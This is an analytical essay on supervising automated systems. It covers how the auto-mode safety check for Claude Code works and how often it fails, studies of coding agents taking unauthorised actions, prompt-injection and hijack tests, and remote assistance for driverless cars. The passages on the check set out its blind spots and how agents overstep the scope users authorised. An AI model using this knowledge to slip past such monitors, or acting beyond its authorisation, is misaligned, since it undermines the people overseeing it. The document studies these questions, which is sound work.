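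The check is a general language model with a long set of written instructions. It first gives a yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Its instructions are to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks, and to compare that effect with more than 20 blocking rules. These rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. After going through a short list of exceptions, the model checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent came up with by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

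The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive explanations can't lead to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions. This makes it harder for hostile text in a file or web page to affect its decisions, but it may be unable to determine whose job or file a command refers to.

When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the same thing. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the program stops. The check should never approve certain kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these has to run it personally or leave auto mode.

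A needless block usually leads to just one retry. A needless takeover of a car is far worse, so the expected-harm condition allows the check many more false alarms than a safety driver.

The check only loosely resembles the Blocker, which had no written rules and learned about catastrophes entirely from labels. Anthropic describes no training of the check on users' approvals or refusals. The general model presumably learned in part from human preferences, as most language models do, but not about this task in particular. Human labels are used mainly for testing. Anthropic collected real cases in which an employee had refused a dangerous action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and engineers used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the check should see. People therefore mostly set the rules and use labels to test how well they work.

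The test that Anthropic reported in March 2026 included 52 of those cases, and the full check missed 17 percent of them. It also needlessly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, so adding the second stage made the check more convenient but somewhat less safe.

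The measured miss rate was 17 percent, but with 52 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The check may also miss more on new cases, since the engineers had tuned the system on these ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as permission for it. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for somebody who already reviews every action carefully.

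### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In its August announcement, Anthropic reported an experiment on how carefully people review permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the trained check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

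Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If commands had needed approval from both the testers and the check, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than by the check alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked and 5 percent of those it missed. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so these testers would have been a poor backup.

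The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The check's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like the loss of vigilance that Mackworth measured, although those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about developers at work. Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Developers might check more carefully when their own database is at risk. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Even so, the gap is very large. If developers working on their own projects had four times the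 testers' catch rate, they would still catch only 54 percent.

Anthropic tried to answer the objection about real work using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

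These are real projects, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Developers who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work is risky, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm whichever mode they used. If the safety systems flag many auto-mode sessions in which the check had already stopped the dangerous action, those sessions also add to the denominator as harmless and lower the percentage. The figures don't measure how often serious harm happens per session or per hour of work in either mode.

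The announcement also cites work by two outside firms that Anthropic brought in. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, supplied artificial attacks, and the check's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09 percent of the attempts succeeded against recent Claude models even with no check running, so the second result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

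The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main conclusion the day after the announcement, arguing that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep anything safe. But Willison pointed to the 11 percent that still got through, asked for more independent confirmation, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

### When the user never stated the rule

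Independent tests are much less favourable, largely because they use harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 software maintenance requests that were vague about the limits of the job, such as which files to clear out. They compared 253 of the agent's actions with an answer key. Of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, 81 percent took effect, partly because more than a third of all the actions were edits inside the project, which the check doesn't examine. Even among the actions it did examine, the check missed 70 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 percent of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the workload is so different.

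*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and on two rivals, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones, so on these tasks the checks did little better than random blocking.

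Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and reran the checks on the same actions.

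| Product | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter or looser threshold can't achieve. Using a stronger model for the check brought no such gain. With Claude Opus 5.5 in place of the usual model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a missing answer as a block. The agents also behaved better. In 384 runs that repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an unauthorised action.

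The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions won't always be. The Claude Code figures are also unstable, since the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions. The tests had no human comparison either. A user who saw the request to delete a colleague's files might have known the unstated rule and refused, or might have clicked "approve" like the testers.

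### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of requests for a single permission.

The two rejection rates alone can't show that people pay more attention to plans than to commands, because they don't measure how many problems people catch. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of them. First plans probably need changes much more often than single commands do, and a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design. But most testers also approved the planted commands, and this combined with the rejection rates makes it likely that people pay more attention to plans.

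Approving a plan and approving a single command also call for different knowledge. When reviewing a plan, the user is the best judge of whether the agent has understood what they want. Approving a command requires technical knowledge of its side effects, and the request usually comes while the user is thinking about something else. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a bad approach (54 percent) or changed more than they asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

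Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look, perhaps because they use agents more. These figures are self-reported, but few people would exaggerate how often they skip a close look.

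Better approval requests can recover some of the lost attention. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In one, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file containing the full invoices. Participants approved 55 percent of the forbidden actions when they saw a conventional request that described only the next step. When the screen also showed the exact command, the user's original instruction and a log of what the agent had done, they approved 32.5 percent. Summarising the consequence in one sentence lowered this to 24.2 percent, though that last drop could be chance.

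The extra information raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 with the summary and 39 with the log alone. At half a minute each, 100 requests a day would take most of an hour, so this kind of review suits a few important decisions better than a constant stream.

In one study, having a check pick out those few decisions and leave them to the person did not improve the results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who decided on every action blocked 60 percent of the seven. For another group, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the person. This group blocked 54 percent of the seven, even though the model had referred all seven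 to them.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did even worse, blocking about 40 percent. They mostly chose "ask me" and then said yes when asked. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but was hardly harmful.

Still, the people in Yan's study blocked far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. They read plain-language descriptions of only 18 actions, more than a third of which were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long run of good ones. A figure for how well people catch bad actions means little without the number of requests they see and the share that are bad.

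### Supervising by interruption

Before auto mode existed, some users were already moving away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

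Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in. It argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because that would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The experiment in August supports the argument against compulsory approval, but the evidence that interruption works as a safeguard is weaker. In a large sample of interruptions that Claude classified by reason, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible, but advance approval matters most for those. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the beginning.

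An agent can also stop by itself when it is unsure. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in sessions that open-source developers agreed to make public. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. These developers are early adopters and may not be typical, but their sessions, unlike Anthropic's data, are open for anyone to examine.

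The most common form of supervision in those sessions, ahead of approval and interruption, was correction after the agent had finished. Users waited and then told the agent what was wrong after about 46 percent of prompts, which is closer to labelling than to live control.

### What an approval is worth as a label

Training a check to imitate human approvals, as Saunders and colleagues did, would work badly with users' clicks as labels, even if a company had millions of them. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' clicks would have labelled 86 percent of the clearly dangerous commands as safe, and a model that imitated the testers perfectly would approve those commands. More data wouldn't correct a mistake that most labellers share.

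Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a related warning in *Let the Agent Do It?* after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. Someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of request may be tired or short of time, so a system shouldn't treat repeated approval as a settled preference. A refusal is also ambiguous, because it may rule out one command or the whole approach, and a single button can't record which.

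Approval also drifts in code review, where people judge finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate for code changes proposed by AI agents rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent as the reviewers gained experience, while their requests for changes fell by half. They may have learned which changes to trust, or they may have stopped looking so closely. Their reviews took longer, which seems to count against carelessness, but a growing backlog could also explain that. An "approved" label from an experienced reviewer might therefore reflect better judgement or less scrutiny.

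Refusals, corrections and rejected plans are probably better training data than approvals, because each takes the user some effort and reveals something about what they wanted. But they are much rarer. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of dangerous overreach for its March test, despite having a whole company of daily users, because an agent had to attempt something dangerous and somebody had to notice.

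## Remote help for driverless vehicles

A coding agent that stops to wait for its user mainly loses time, but a driverless car that stops may be blocking a traffic lane, with passengers inside who can't drive it away. The companies that run these cars employ people to help remotely. The car contacts them when it needs help, so most of them don't have to watch a road for hours the way the operator at Tempe did.

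A distant person can either advise a vehicle that keeps driving itself, which is called *remote assistance*, or steer and brake it, which is called *remote driving*. Waymo relies on assistance, while Tesla also lets its staff drive remotely. Much of the public information about both comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Executives at Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility also sent letters.

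### One request to Waymo and one to Tesla

Suppose a Waymo car finds its lane blocked. According to Waymo's letter, the request goes roughly like this:

1. The car's software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even if it could confidently go on alone.
2. Waymo's system assigns a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request. Until then, the agent has not been watching the car.
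3. While the agent looks at the scene, the car remains in charge of its own driving. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers.
4. Otherwise the agent answers the question or suggests a path. The average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds".
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. The agent returns to the pool.

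In one video that Waymo cites, the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, then merged back into the road at the agent's suggestion.

A request to Tesla starts in much the same way. The car or a passenger requests help, and internal software assigns the request to an operator. Operators can't connect to cars at will. The operator can advise the car, change its path or send a single command, such as to move slightly forwards or backwards, go to a new destination or reboot.

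If none of this works, Tesla's operator may drive the car remotely. The car must be stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour when the operator takes over, and its software first checks the connection and the car's condition. The operator can then drive it clear at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla describes this as a last resort for rare cases, which avoids waiting for staff or the emergency services to move the car by hand.

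Waymo has a much more limited tool for a car stranded next to the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

A Waymo agent normally answers the car's questions live, and the car may ignore the answers, while a Tesla operator who takes the controls is operating the car. That operator must also complete a full handover and understand an unfamiliar street from video before moving the car.

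### What the seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff followed up the letters with further questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, lists the delays that the companies gave for a message travelling one way between vehicle and person.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Stated one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None given |
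| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve the vehicle's own | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | None given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
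| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | Worst case 333 ms |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 6 metres at 45, not counting the operator's reaction time. Tesla's speed cap therefore partly compensates for the delay.

No study or federal standard has established how much delay is dangerous in remote assistance. Markey's office objects that the delay is two thirds longer for Waymo's staff in the Philippines than for its American staff. But the difference is a tenth of a second, in which a pedestrian walks about 14 centimetres. If the agent takes three seconds to answer, the pedestrian walks more than 4 metres. An answer becomes outdated mainly because a person needs time to think, so moving the agents closer would help very little.

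All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help their vehicles. May Mobility argued that the numbers could be misleading because companies measure this differently. Waymo said the number of requests for help was a trade secret, and that it was immaterial because the cars resolve most requests on their own.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which give more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working round the clock provide about 700,000 minutes a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride, including the time they spend waiting for requests. That is too little for people to be secretly doing most of the driving. But the figures don't show how often agents help. If a request took 20 seconds of an agent's time, the figures would fit five requests on every ride or one request in a hundred rides.

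To judge how safe the arrangement is, an outsider would need to know how often agents give a wrong answer and how often the car acts on it. The number of requests wouldn't show either of these.

### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

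An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. One more car followed it, and there was no crash.

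The car waited for one person's answer and acted on it at once. If Waymo had instead saved the answer only as a label, someone could have corrected it before training.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is most believable when the car's own sensors can show that the advice is wrong, as they did with the cyclist in Waymo's video. In Austin, the car should have waited because of what the lights and stop arms meant, but it had requested help because it was unsure of their meaning, so it had little independent evidence to reject the answer.

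Some invented numbers show how much weight a single answer can carry. Suppose the car's software gives a 60 percent probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After one "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3 percent

Waiting takes perhaps a minute, so a 3 percent chance of driving past children as they board is still far too high. A second "No" from another agent would lower it to about 0.06 percent if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but they may not be, because both agents would be looking at the same picture. A designer could also have the car act on a "Yes" immediately, since a mistaken "Yes" only causes a delay, but wait for more evidence after a "No".

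The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". Markey's office suggested that the agent may have had no US driving licence or may have seen an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and the stop arms were out before and after the reply. Four drivers had already passed the bus by then, which might have made it look inactive.

Phil Koopman, who works on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an earlier case in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported. Koopman concludes that whether the remote person has a steering wheel matters less than whether their decision can hurt someone. By that standard, a remote operator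 who decides whether a light is red is doing part of the driving, just as they would be if they braked for it.

### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote operators have crashed its cars while driving them. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three such crashes from reports Tesla filed with NHTSA.

| Date | Why the car needed help | What the operator hit | Speed |
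|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | It would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | A safety monitor requested help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | It had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

More such crashes have followed. By late November 2026, the newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, had counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself. Two of the five reports mentioned the remote operator only in the written description, not in the field that records who was driving, so a search of that field alone would miss them.

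Motorhead also found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Both companies say their staff don't drive remotely, so this doesn't show that their staff would drive any better.

Nobody outside Tesla can turn the five crashes into a rate, because the company doesn't disclose how often or how far its operators drive. Five crashes in 50 sessions would be a terrible record, but five in 50,000 might be acceptable, given that the cars were moving slowly. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is to be expected because the reports cover only crashes.

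The speed cap probably limits the damage. A car at 10 miles an hour has about a twentieth of the energy it has at 45, and the Houston crash caused only minor property damage. But the cap doesn't help the operator see a stump in the grass. Someone standing beside the car might have noticed it, and on a dead-end street, waiting for that person might have caused little trouble. In a busy traffic lane, waiting would be riskier, and the case for remote driving would be stronger.

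### Acting before the answer and waiting too long for it

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the type of crash, so the car pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Koopman, the car had sent a crash alert to its remote operations centre but moved without waiting for a reply.

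The car therefore had remote help available and didn't use it. Koopman points out that remote assistance works only if the software requests help when it should, and in this case the software also needed to wait for that help. Reaching a person faster wouldn't have been enough. Waymo says its crash alerts are designed to reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but its cars are also designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, since a car stopped in traffic may get hit again, but it is dangerous if the software fails to detect a person under the car.

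Waiting for remote help can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

A small pool of agents can serve thousands of cars as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose 70 agents each answer three requests a minute, for a total of 210. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 300 a minute, 90 more cars join the queue every minute. After five minutes, 450 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than two minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the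 time.

Labelling doesn't have this problem, since 450 pictures of dark traffic lights can wait until the next day. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of live questions but removes a check at some junctions, so the driving policy has to be good enough to handle those junctions without it.

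### From an incident to a recall

A request for help also records a situation that was difficult for the vehicle. Motional explains in its letter that plans reviewed by its agents can become training data, along with the vehicle's sensor data. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved its software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, that share fell to about 6 percent.

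That is encouraging, but the figure is a share of interactions, so it could fall even if the number of obstacle cases didn't. For example, if 90 of 100 interactions in 2022 were about obstacles, and the other 10 grew to 1,410 while obstacle cases stayed at 90, the obstacle share would drop to 6 percent. Motional hasn't published the totals needed to tell whether obstacle cases fell.

Before an agent's answer is added to the training data, someone should review the recording and correct the label if it is wrong. In the Austin case, the agent's answer would have taught the policy that a bus with its stop arms out is not a school bus with active signals. May Mobility reviews its logs for sessions that its agents could have handled better and rebuilds them as simulations, but it uses these to train the agents, not the vehicles. In Austin, both the agents and the software might have needed training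 on the corrected example.

Engineers can then retrain the policy or write a rule, test the new version against the recorded event using counterfactual simulation, as described earlier, and send it to every car. If the fault is a safety defect, American law also requires a *recall*, a formal notice to NHTSA of the defect and its remedy. The remedy for a software fault is usually an update, which the cars may already have when the company files the notice.

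Waymo's school bus problem shows how long the process can take:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo completes a software fix on all the affected cars |
| Later in November 2025 | Austin's school district reports five more incidents that month, after Waymo's updates |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
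| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new investigation into whether the fix was adequate |

The fix took only a month from the start of the investigation, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

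These counts show that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have helped. The fleet had grown and people were watching more closely for violations by then, so reports could have risen even if each car was making fewer mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. That may mean later changes worked, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because schools close for the summer and not every school bus has a camera to catch a car that passes it.

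The incident on 12 January also suggests that updating the driving software could not have fixed the problem completely. The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. This car stopped and asked for help, and a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Better training of the software might have made the request unnecessary, but as long as the car could ask for an answer and act on it, an agent's mistake could separately cause the same violation.

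Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools during pickup and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. This restriction needed no retraining and could have taken effect the same day. Waymo refused, saying that its updated cars already did better than human drivers around school buses.

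Koopman disputes this in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimating that Waymo's record might be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Koopman also suggests other temporary measures, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses. The five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January show that the human standard is not high, but one morning on one street is too little evidence to decide which side is right.

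Waymo has since had to fix other behaviour around unusual traffic control. In November 2026, California banned its cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a police vehicle weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall two days later. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the problems affected all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars and included entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

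In this case Waymo restricted where the cars could go while it worked on the software, which it had declined to do around Austin's schools. Hogan argues that such situations are hard to write down as rules because people handle them by reading each other's intentions and improvising. That also makes them natural cases for remote advice, but a remote agent who sees a police officer's gesture on a screen for a few seconds may misread it too.

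### Rules for remote staff

No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States, and company practices vary widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Only Waymo uses staff overseas, and they make up about half of its remote staff on duty. They hold Philippine driving licences and receive training in American road rules, and Waymo says that its US staff handle the most complex tasks.

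The industry has written a voluntary guide to good practice, and an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo followed it. Companies also face some binding requirements. Zoox trains its staff to meet rules set by California's motor vehicle department, and its federal exemption for driverless vehicles without conventional controls sets conditions on remote guidance. These requirements cover training and reporting, but don't make companies publish how often agents give wrong answers.

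Markey's office has announced plans for a bill that would require companies to report more and set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is acceptable. The reporting would probably do the most good. It isn't clear that limits on delay or location would have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the agent was already in the United States.

Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for any negligent driving while the computer is in charge, including when it follows an agent's bad advice. The companies say that an agent only advises and the computer is responsible for safety, so where the law provides no way to hold a computer or its maker accountable, possibly nobody is accountable. Koopman opposes shifting the blame to the agents, who may have little time and a limited view. If the manufacturer has to pay for an agent's wrong "No", it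 has a reason to improve the agent's screen, check the answers and design cars that send agents fewer questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous.

The NTSB may recommend some of these changes when it finishes its investigation of the Austin incidents. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in early 2026. The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has often failed to respond satisfactorily to earlier ones on automated vehicles.

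## What is lost when no person has live authority

*Live authority* is the power to stop a running system or replace its action. A remote agent answering a driverless car's question can cause a violation within seconds by giving the wrong answer, as in Austin, or prevent one just as quickly by giving the right answer. Someone labelling the recording the next day can't prevent it. The case for keeping a person with live authority rests on the occasions when the machine fails and any later correction comes too late, so that person doesn't have to be better than the machine on average.

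### The time before a correction

Until the company has noticed a fault, retrained the policy and sent out the new version, every copy keeps the fault. Suppose F vehicles each meet a troublesome situation r times a day, the policy gets it wrong in a share ε of cases, and the fix arrives after τ days. Then

errors before the fix = F × r × ε × τ

If 3,000 cars each meet a certain temporary road sign once in 100 days, and their driving policy misreads it one time in ten, the fleet makes three errors a day. It would make 90 errors during a fix that took a month, and another 240 if nobody noticed the problem for the first 80 days. A person who caught half of the errors would prevent 165 of the 330, though their needless interventions would cause some harm.

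A shared policy can also make many errors happen at once. If 1,000 human drivers each independently have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a new road marking, on average one of them will misread it, and hardly ever more than five. If 1,000 cars run one policy with the same chance of error, they will usually all read a new marking correctly, but they will all misread about one marking in a thousand. The average number of errors per marking is the same, but a thousand cars in the wrong lane are far harder for a city to cope with than one.

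People's errors aren't fully independent either, since operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same mistake 18 months apart. One correction to a shared policy also reaches every copy, but only after somebody has found it.

Failures are especially hard to fix afterwards when the situation is so new that nobody has labelled anything like it, or when nobody can undo the harm.

### Qantas Flight 72

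On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of three units that supply the aircraft's computers with flight data began sending false values. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected itself and the captain took manual control.

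The false values included *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Two minutes after the fault began, the flight computers reacted to a false reading by pitching the nose down sharply. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

The captain immediately pulled back on the control stick, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, and the captain returned it to its assigned altitude after it had dropped 690 feet. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the computers commanded a second, milder one, and the controls again took at least two seconds to respond.

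Airbus had designed the computers to cope with a faulty unit. They compared all three angle readings and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well except when false spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had not uncovered that problem. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. A policy trained on recorded flights would therefore have had no example of this failure to learn from.

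Meanwhile, the captain had to decide which instruments to trust. The speed and altitude on his display were jumping about, and warnings sounded for both stall and overspeed, implying that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast at once. According to the ATSB, he used the first officer's display and the standby instruments instead. After the second dive, he switched off the automatic thrust and flew by hand for the remaining 45 minutes to Learmonth airport.

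Expert help from a distance achieved little. The crew called Qantas's maintenance staff in Sydney by satellite phone. The staff could confirm the faults over a data link but couldn't work out the cause, according to the ATSB's preliminary report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2008). They suggested turning off one of the flight computers, which had no apparent effect on the false readings.

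The autopilot had already disconnected, and somebody had to fly the aircraft while its computers were receiving false data. Still, the crew's contribution is easy to exaggerate. They couldn't prevent either dive, and most of the injuries came from the first. The command that caused the first dive lasted less than two seconds, so it may have ended at about the time the captain's controls began to work. The ATSB also thought it very unlikely that this design fault could have led to anything worse. An aircraft built to fly without pilots would need some other way to keep flying when its computers receive false data, and its designers would have to anticipate the kind of failure that Airbus missed.

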